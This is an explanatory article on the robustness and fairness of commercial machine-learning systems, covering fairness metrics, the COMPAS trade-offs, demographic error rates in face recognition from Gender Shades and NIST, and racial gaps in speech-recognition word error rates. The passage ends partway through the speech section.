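# Robustness and fairness of machine-learning systems trained by large technology companies

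## What robustness, fairness and an audit are

Researchers, regulators and customers test machine-learning systems for robustness and fairness. These systems get their behaviour from fitting a model to many examples, whereas older software followed rules that an engineer wrote. A robust model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs or setting change in ways that should not matter. A fair model, in the sense that a test can measure, treats groups of people alike on a stated metric, such as the share of wrong answers each group receives. A few large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, train models that recognise faces, transcribe speech, place adverts and answer questions for billions of people, so a weakness in one model can appear in many places at once. Much of the vocabulary of robustness and fairness is older than these products. Part of it comes from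 US employment law of the 1970s, and part from a 2016 dispute over software that scored criminal defendants.

### How a model reaches people

The company that trains a model is its developer. Sometimes the developer offers the model to the public in its own products, as when a phone maker trains a dictation model and ships it in its phones. It can also rent the model out through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send an input, such as a sound recording, and get back an output, such as the text. With an API, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, stay on the developer's machines.

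A model can also be part of another firm's product. For example, a software company might buy API access to a large language model, add its own instructions and scoring rules, and sell the result to employers as a tool for sorting job applications. The employer is then the deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make or inform decisions. An applicant whom the employer rejects may not know that a model was used or whose it was.

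This layering makes faults hard to locate. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that some failures arise from interactions between a system's layers and cannot be attributed to the model alone. They drew 43 requirements for testing robustness from 74 earlier publications and presented them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners supported nearly all of them and added one that was missing from the literature, on components and suppliers outside the organisation's control.

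Most outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, code or training data. Other kinds of access support stronger conclusions. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so most companies guard them. Training data usually stay private even when a developer publishes its weights, because the data raise privacy and copyright questions that companies would rather avoid.

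An ordinary user sees even less. A rejected job applicant can't tell from a single decision whether the system treats groups unequally. The employer has all the decisions but may not know which group each applicant belongs to, or which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

### Robustness

Owotogbe and colleagues define robustness as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. The word covers three situations that require different tests.

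Ordinary variation means everyday differences between inputs, such as blur in a photograph, a dog barking behind a voice or a typing error in a question. A tester can create it by running the model on a picture whose correct label is known, then blurring the picture and running the model again. Because nothing else has changed, any change in the answer comes from the blur.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may be used in another hospital with different machines, staff and patients. Owotogbe and colleagues group ordinary variation and distribution shift under "non-adversarial robustness", but shift is much harder to test. Testers have to collect fresh data in the new setting and establish the right answers again, and when accuracy falls, any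 of several simultaneous changes may be the cause.

In a deliberate attack, a person searches for an input that makes the model fail, so average performance is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a model goes wrong on one in 10,000 rewordings of a question. That is excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker with a program that can try 10,000 rewordings in an afternoon would probably find a failure.

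Evidence about one kind of change therefore does not carry over to another, and "this model is robust" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies the model, the change, and the level of performance the model must maintain under that change. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the tester adds random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test does not show that the classifier would stay accurate in fog or poor lighting.

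Deciding which changes "should not matter" also takes judgement. A typing error in a medical question should not change the answer, but inserting "no" before "chest pain" should. Other cases are disputed. A patient's sex has no obvious bearing on advice about a broken wrist, but a doctor may have good reason to consider it when the complaint is chest pain. The designer of a robustness test has to settle such cases before counting failures.

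### Measuring fairness

A model's headline score is usually an average over everyone in the test set, so it can hide poor performance on a smaller group. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time for 80% of its users and 74% of the time for the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.94. But the model is wrong about once in every four attempts for the smaller group, compared with once in a hundred for everyone else, and 87% of all errors fall on that group. If the group made up only 2% of users, with the same 74% accuracy, the overall figure would be 98.5% and would hide the problem even more.

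A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two or more groups. Here the gap in accuracy is 25 percentage points. The gap can also mislead, since a developer could close it by making the model worse for the majority, until accuracy was 74% for everyone. Careful testers therefore report each group's rate beside the difference. They also divide the groups into subgroups, which are sets of people who share one or more attributes, because a figure for all women can hide a failure on darker-skinned women, just as a figure for all users can hide a failure on women.

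Accuracy is only one thing to compare. Many systems select or flag some people and not others, and the literature on these systems mostly uses three families of metric. Let D = 1 mean that the system selects or flags a person, let Y = 1 mean that the person actually has the property in question (for example, will repay the loan or will commit another crime), and let S be the score on which the decision is based.

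Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, holds when the system selects the same share of each group:

Pr(D = 1 | group A) = Pr(D = 1 | group B)

The truth, Y, appears nowhere in the formula. A tester needs only the decisions and the group labels.

Equal error rates bring the truth in. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the property whom the system flags anyway, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the property whom it misses. Both must match:

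Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, group B)

Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, group A) = Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, group B)

Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on what a flag does to a person. When a flag means jail, the greater harm is a false positive. In hiring, where a flag means being selected, the greater harm is a false negative, because a qualified applicant is turned away. Some hiring studies therefore compare only the rates at which qualified people in each group are selected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports this comparison as the "equal opportunity difference".

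Calibration concerns what a score means. It holds when people with the same score have the same chance of having the property, whatever their group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, group B), for every score s

Predictive parity is similar to calibration but applies to the final decision. It requires that, among the people the system flags, the share who truly have the property be equal across groups. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the people above it score mostly around 0.9 in one group and around 0.6 in the other. A flag will then be right far more often in the first group, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

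### The four-fifths rule

Strict demographic parity is almost never met, so anyone who applies it needs a tolerance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, issued the best-known one jointly with three other federal bodies in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Enforcers divide the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the rate of the group with the highest. A result below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

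Suppose a screening program accepts 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 45 / 60 = 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the program fails. To pass, it would have to accept at least 48% of women.

The ratio is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into it. With 20 men and 20 women, rates of 60% and 45% mean 12 people against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 of each, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Under the EEOC guidelines, a gap that fails the four-fifths test may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a gap that passes may still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. If a program passes 97% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.93, well above four-fifths, but the program rejects the second group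 at more than three times the rate of the first.

Computer scientists often call this ratio "disparate impact", after the legal idea that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* also uses the term, but it divides the disadvantaged group's rate by that of a "privileged" group named in advance, whereas the guidelines use the group with the highest rate. The ratio is not the same as the legal idea, as *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) points out. A low ratio is evidence of a gap, but a court would still have to consider whether the practice caused it, whether the job justifies the practice, and whether an equally good alternative would do less harm. The guidelines' legal standing is also now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of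 Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and the EEOC has moved to rescind them, though the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that the statute behind them remains in force.

### Why the metrics conflict

It would be convenient if a good enough model could satisfy every metric at once. In general it cannot, and the obstacle is arithmetic.

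This came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe answered that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both sides correct. COMPAS met predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of cut-offs.

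Chouldechova then showed why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who truly have the property. Correct flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and false flags a share (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right side of the equation. The false positive rates must then differ too, unless the model makes no false flags. The table shows an example with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

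| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| With the property | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Without the property | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of the people the system flags have the property, and the system misses a fifth of the people who have it. But a person without the property is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If a flag added twelve months to a sentence, people without the property would serve an extra 2.4 months on average in group A and 0.6 in group B.

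A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making flags less reliable in one group or missing more true cases in the other. Raising group B's rate to 20% while still catching four-fifths of its true cases would produce 160 false flags and 160 correct ones, so only half the flags in group B would be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct would mean catching only 100 of its 500 true cases.

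The same identity accounts for much of what ProPublica found. The recorded reoffending rates in the Broward County data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended, which raises the ratio further. This doesn't show that the scores were just, because the calculation relies on recorded outcomes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates and every metric based on them are distorted.

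Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. First, the score must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in either group have the property. Second, people with the property must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must be true of people without it.

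Let x be the average score of people in a group who lack the property, and y the average score of those who have it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect.

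Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, which shows that risk scores can nearly meet all the conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem applies whether the scores come from software or a human judge.

Because of its exceptions, the theorem does not excuse every gap between groups. In a test of face recognition, the tester decides how many of the photo pairs show the same person and can use the same proportion for every group. Base rates are then equal, and the theorem does not rule out equal error rates. Speech transcription has a correct answer for practically every recording, so near-perfect performance is a reasonable goal. The conflict is most severe where a model predicts an uncertain future and the groups' recorded outcomes differ, as in lending or criminal justice.

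Demographic parity is stricter in one respect, because even a perfect model can fail it. A flawless model applied to groups A and B would flag 50% of one and 20% of the other. If the flag is a benefit, the ratio of those rates is 0.4, half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Achieving demographic parity there would require the system to depart from the recorded outcomes, which may be right if those outcomes reflect past discrimination. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the formulas do not determine whether the system should depart from those outcomes.

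### Where robustness and fairness meet

A model with poor robustness makes more errors for one group than for another when that group's inputs are more often unusual. Suppose a transcription model gets 98% of words right on clear recordings and 70% on noisy ones, whoever is speaking. In one group, 5% of recordings are noisy. In another, whose members mostly call from cheap phones on busy streets, 40% are. The model then gets 96.6% of words right for the first group and 86.8% for the second, so its error rate is nearly four times as high for the second group.

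The developer could correctly reply that the model handles comparable recordings equally well. That is useful to an engineer, since better handling of noise would shrink the gap without any reference to groups, but it does not help the person on the busy street. The reply is even weaker when the "unusual" feature is an accent or a skin tone, because those are unusual only relative to the data the developer collected, and the developer could have collected other data.

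A model can also have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a face-recognition model's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% in dim light for every group, and dim photographs are equally common in all groups. The model has no accuracy gap between groups, but it is not robust to dim light. Another model's accuracy might stay at 99% for one group and 90% for another through blur, noise and a change of camera. Improving one property does not automatically improve the other, and Owotogbe and colleagues list fairness among the properties that a developer may have to trade off against robustness.

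### What makes a test an audit

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, reported to someone other than the team that built it. Most of the testing developers do on their own models is not auditing, because the results stay with the people who have a product to ship. Owotogbe and colleagues add that a test yields observations, such as 91% accuracy on noisy images, whereas an auditor must judge whether those observations adequately support the claim at issue and state the limits of that judgement.

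An audit's result depends largely on the stated standard. COMPAS passed when the standard was predictive parity and failed when it was equal error rates, on the same defendants and scores. A finding that a system "is biased" or "is fair" means little unless the reader knows which metric the auditor chose and how large a gap would have counted as a failure.

The choice between selection rates and error rates depends partly on what data is available. Selection rates require only outputs and group labels, so an outsider with API access and a set of test applications can compute them. Error rates also require the right answers, which are easy to get for a photograph of a known person or a recording with a checked transcript. For a hiring system they are mostly unavailable, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

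## Face analysis: error rates by skin colour, sex and region of birth

Software that analyses faces performs at least three tasks, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. Press coverage tends to call all such software "facial recognition".

Classification software labels a single photograph, for example as male or female. Verification software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. Search software compares one photograph with a gallery, which is a stored collection of photographs, and returns anyone who looks similar enough. Engineers write verification as 1:1 and search as 1:N, where N is the size of the gallery.

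A classifier learns its categories in training. Verification and search instead compare faces, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. The system can make a false match, where it treats two people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it fails to match two images of the same person.

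### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in this area, tested how well commercial products told women from men at different skin tones. It found that existing test sets were poorly suited to the question because they contained mostly people with lighter skin, who made up 79.6% of one US government set and 86.2% of another common set.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high share of women, and the countries' populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The two researchers and a third annotator labelled each face by sex, based on names, titles and appearance, and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A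 surgical dermatologist settled the final skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

The audit covered products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7% on a two-way choice where random guessing would be wrong half the time. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. These rates correspond to about 94 of 271 women and 3 of 385 men, so chance can't explain the gap. Each rate is the worst among the three products, and the two may come from different products.

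The audit's design cannot establish why the error rates differed. About 97% of the darker-skinned people in the set sat in African parliaments, and 87% of the lighter-skinned people sat in Nordic ones, so differences in cameras, lighting, hair or dress between parliaments could have contributed. South Africa is the only country in the set with many people in both skin groups, but its sample includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The portraits were also easy to classify, with steady lighting and cooperative subjects, so error rates might differ on street photographs. The products offered only two gender labels, so the audit could not show how they treat transgender people.

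*Gender Shades* did not test face recognition, but Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited it as evidence against recognition algorithms. Its results are also outdated, since they describe products from 2017 and a re-test of the same companies' products a year later found lower error rates.

Error rates still differ between groups in newer tasks that resemble classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs separate programmes for face recognition and other face analysis, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. One of the analysis tests covers age estimation, which websites use for age checks. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an Onfido algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males in the May 2026 results, among the lowest rates any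 algorithm had achieved.

### NIST's study of recognition

In 2019, Grother and colleagues at NIST measured how error rates in face verification and search differed between demographic groups, on a far larger scale than *Gender Shades* had for classification. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

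False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the high-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common in women than in men, and in children and the elderly than in middle-aged adults. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

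NIST tested search algorithms on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. It singled out the higher false match rates for African American women because a false match in a search can lead to a false accusation. But some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches between groups, so a large gap is avoidable.

These comparisons use one fixed threshold for each algorithm. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold until every group has the same false match rate, then compare false non-matches. This removes the largest gap, which is in false match rates. Deployed systems nearly always use one threshold for everybody, because their operators cannot know in advance who will stand in front of the camera.

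### Why the two errors have different causes

False match rates vary between groups because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups, so more of those pairs pass the common threshold. A shift that would be hard to notice in the average scores can greatly increase false matches. For example, if the scores of non-matching pairs follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average, about 0.003% of those pairs will match falsely. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only three standard deviations above its average, and 0.135% of its non-matching pairs will match falsely, which is 43 times as many.

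Scores can be displaced even when the photographs are good. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives under-representation in the training images as one possible cause. The 2019 study found some evidence for this. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the study did not examine training data, so this explanation remains an inference.

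False non-matches depend much more on photography. An under-exposed picture of a dark-skinned person loses detail, and so does an over-exposed picture of a fair-skinned one. If staff do not adjust the camera for a very tall or very short traveller, it captures the face at an angle. On US mugshots, which police took with equipment standardised for good pictures across races, African American and white people had the lowest false non-match rates. On the poorer US border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. This suggests that the high rates on border photographs came from picture quality rather than a general difficulty in matching pictures of black people.

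Poor images can cause false matches as well as false non-matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores for different people, and that false matches increase as a face turns away from the camera. How poor images change the gaps between groups is still not well understood. Better cameras and lighting should reduce false non-matches but may leave the gap in false matches unchanged.

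### Newer results

NIST keeps testing new algorithms and publishes a table of error rates by group. In the verification table, each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%. The two people in each pair share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These shared traits make the test harder than comparing random strangers, but also realistic for an impostor who picks a plausible target.

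Grother uses a 2023 algorithm from the Slovak firm Innovatrics as an example. *A Critical Choice*, an undated page by the US vendor Paravision, gives the worst-group error rates of two other algorithms from NIST's table.

| Algorithm | Group | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics (2023) | Polish men, 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Innovatrics (2023) | Kenyan women, 20 and under | 1 in 200 |
| Innovatrics (2023) | Nigerian women, over 65 | 1 in 72 |
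| paravision_013 (worst group) | Eastern European males, 12–20 | 1 in 1,160 |
| toshiba_008 (worst group) | West African women, 65–99 | 1 in 230 |

At the same threshold, the Innovatrics algorithm is about 220 times as likely to confuse two older Nigerian women as two young Polish men. The false match rate for Toshiba's worst group is about five times that for Paravision's worst group. The two algorithms have nearly equal overall false non-match rates, at 0.17% and 0.19%, so a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have little reason to choose between them.

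Paravision chose a comparison in which it ranks first, so its page doesn't show how the market as a whole performs. The page reports that older West African women had the highest false match rate for all the other vendors among the 25 compared. The highest of these rates was about 1 in 50, more than 24 times Paravision's rate for its own worst group.

The same rows show how much a ranking depends on the metric. Paravision had the lowest worst-group rate, but its best group had no false matches, so its ratio of worst to best rate is infinite. A table sorted by that ratio would put it last. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing firm Fime and academic partners, which concluded more generally that no single fairness metric reliably assesses demographic bias in these systems.

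NIST's 2022 follow-up found that the gaps had narrowed since 2019, though by an amount that was hard to measure, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Gaps remained in the latest verification results, which Singal (2026) covered in September 2026 in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. New entrants to the search test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. Because weaker algorithms tend to have larger gaps, this rule could reduce the average gap in later search results even if no existing product improves.

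### Which companies take part

Participation is voluntary, and most of the developers are specialist biometrics firms. Some larger technology companies have also taken part. Toshiba appears in the rows above, Biometric Update lists NEC among the high scorers, and the NIST (2020) verification report includes algorithms from Intel and Acer. Microsoft submitted algorithms to the 2019 study, but Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google did not.

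This leaves a gap for the systems the public encounters most. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at about one in a million, a figure Grother quotes as Apple's claim. Customers cannot use this single rate to work out the chance for older Nigerian women. Even when companies do take part, NIST tests the algorithm they submit, which may be a prototype, rather than the finished product with its own camera and threshold.

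### Do large ratios between tiny rates matter?

The industry's main reply to the 2019 study was that an error rate a hundred times higher than another can still be very low. Parker made this argument for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020). One of Parker's examples is an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for black women and 0.025% for black men. The rate for black women is ten times that for white men, which makes the white men's rate 0.01%. Parker adds that only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group on the mugshots.

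This is a reasonable reply for verification. If 1,000 impostors each try once to unlock a stranger's phone, the expected number of successes is 0.1 at a rate of 0.01% and 1 at a rate of 0.1%. The phone's owner bears the risk, which is low in both cases. The reply is weaker at the rates in the table above, since about 14 of the 1,000 impostors would get in at a rate of 1 in 72.

Search is different, because the software has to reject every person in the gallery. If each comparison is independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false match is

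1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FMR is the false match rate for one comparison. When N × FMR is well below 1, the chance is close to N × FMR, so it grows in step with the gallery. The table applies Parker's two rates to galleries in which everyone belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

| People in gallery | N × FMR at 0.01% | Chance of a false match | N × FMR at 0.1% | Chance of a false match |
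|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 10 | over 99.9% |

Parker mentions the 250 passengers on a flight as a gallery small enough to limit false matches. With a gallery of that size, these rates would produce a false match in one of every 40 searches at the lower rate and in more than one in five at the higher.

An operator would respond by raising the threshold, which lowers every group's rate but usually leaves the rates unequal. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated in December 2025) gives results for a gallery of about 350,000 people, with the threshold set so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women produce a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in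 the gallery falsely matched someone who was. In another result, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

The harm from false matches depends on how many of the people being checked are in the gallery. Nearly everyone at an aircraft gate is, so there are few chances for a false match, whereas few people at a stadium are on the watchlist. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect 5 false alarms a day. If the visitors and the people on the list came from a group with a false match rate 100 times as high, it should expect nearly 500.

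Parker has a good point about the most extreme numbers. One accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, though the two countries' largest ethnic groups are closely related. Labelling errors or differences in how officials took the pictures probably explain some of that gap, but they are a less plausible explanation for a pattern that recurs across many countries, datasets and algorithms.

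### Where the multiplication fails

N × FMR is the expected number of false matches per search, and it approximates the probability of at least one false match only when it is well below 1. In the bottom row of the table, it reaches 10 at the higher rate, which cannot be a probability. The system is useless for both groups at that point, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, their chances of a false match differ by a factor of only about 1.6, even though their false match rates differ by a factor of 10.

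Real galleries contain people from several demographic groups, and most false matches occur within a group. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how many people from each group are in the gallery, as well as on its total size. In a worked example from NIST, which ignores matches between the sexes, the gallery holds 20,000 women, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 men, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery produce about 200 false alarms by simple multiplication, or 181 by the full formula. A thousand searches for men who are not in it produce 8, even though it holds four times as many men as women.

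The composition of the test gallery also affects the ratios NIST measured. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances of an error. Adjusting for this difference reduces the ratio of 200 to roughly 60. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, and the same adjustment raises their ratio from 19 to about 50. For this reason, NIST warns against applying its search rates to other galleries.

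The formula also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. Some algorithms instead rescale each score based on the whole gallery, or use an index to skip most comparisons, and a few keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Only a direct test of the search algorithm can show how such a system behaves.

### A wrongful arrest

Police investigations often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. Every search for an absent person therefore produces false matches, whatever the person's group, and what matters is how the investigator uses the list. For this reason Grother and colleagues, whom Parker cites, call differences in the false match rate immaterial in this setting.

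Parker wrote that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without any known mistaken arrest. But in January 2020 Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Michigan's state police had searched a still from the shop's security video against a database that included driving-licence photographs, and Williams's picture was among the results. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included the picture to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

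The model mistakenly rated a photograph of the wrong man as similar to a poor-quality still. Such errors are ordinary in this kind of search, and the police should have expected one. Instead, they treated the resemblance as an identification. The line-up added almost no evidence, because the contractor compared Williams's picture with the same video the software had used. Higher false match rates for black faces make a convincing wrong candidate more likely, but a single case can't show whether they contributed to this error.

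Parker expects human reviewers to catch such mistakes, but Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at matching unfamiliar faces. The problem in Detroit has recurred elsewhere. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in which police treated candidates from a search as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate.

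## Speech: transcription errors and scores given to accents

A speech system can mistranscribe a speaker's words, or it can get them right and still return a lower score or a worse answer because of how the speaker sounds. Older products turned speech into text and passed on only the text, so an accent could affect later scoring only through transcription errors. Many newer models take the recording itself as input, so an accent can affect the result even when the model gets the words right.

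Transcription errors can harm people when transcripts are used to assess them. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that transcribe job interviews and score candidates on clarity or keywords, and schools that use speech recognition in oral reading tests. If the software misses a keyword in an interview, the candidate loses credit for it.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate (WER). A tester lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript.

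WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the nurse said he passed the test on Monday" and the system writes "the nurse said that he past the test Monday". It has inserted "that", substituted "past" for "passed" and deleted "on". Three errors in nine words give a word error rate (WER) of 33%, yet any reader would understand the sentence. Now suppose the speaker says "the nurse said he had not passed the test" and the system drops only "not". The WER is 11%, but the meaning is reversed. WER measures how much correction a transcript needs, which is only loosely related to how much harm its errors do.

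### The 2020 study and the acoustic model

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and white Americans from five US cities. The two groups were matched on age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap.

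Speech recognisers of that period typically had two main parts. An acoustic model identified the speech sounds a recording probably contained, and a language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. Either could have caused the gap. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, and a language model trained on little of it might rate correct phrases as improbable.

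Koenecke and colleagues traced the gap to the acoustic models. On a subset of phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the gap was as large as elsewhere, and a preference for some word sequences over others can't explain that. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each step:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

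A model that gives every word in a transcript a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. According to the review *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), three publicly known language models (Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2) had lower average perplexity on the Black speakers' words, so those words were, if anything, easier to predict. The researchers used these models as stand-ins because they did not know which language models the five companies used.

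The test on identical phrases, however, cannot detect errors caused by grammatical differences, because two people who say the same words also use the same grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, looked for errors from both pronunciation and grammar in 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers, using five speech-recognition models. They studied the shortening of final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'", and the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The missing verb had the larger effect on the WER of an utterance. The shortened consonant mostly affected recognition of the word it occurred in, and its effect on WER was significant in only one of the five models. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, although Mojarad and Tang could not rule out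 a moderate interaction.

So pronunciation is probably not the only cause of the gap, but either way, further training on suitable audio can narrow it. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select such audio and then trained an existing recogniser further on it. Errors on African American English fell by 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. If the mainstream error rate stayed the same, these figures imply that the recogniser started with about 25% more errors on African American English than on mainstream American English, whereas the 2020 averages differ by 84%.

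### Has the gap narrowed?

The most direct test would be to run the 2020 recordings through the same companies' current products. The newer studies measure something similar but not identical.

In 2022, Scott, Liang and colleagues tested four companies' speech recognition systems on speakers from Washington State (*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, published in 2025). The Yakama in the table are a Native American people.

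| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Caucasian American | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

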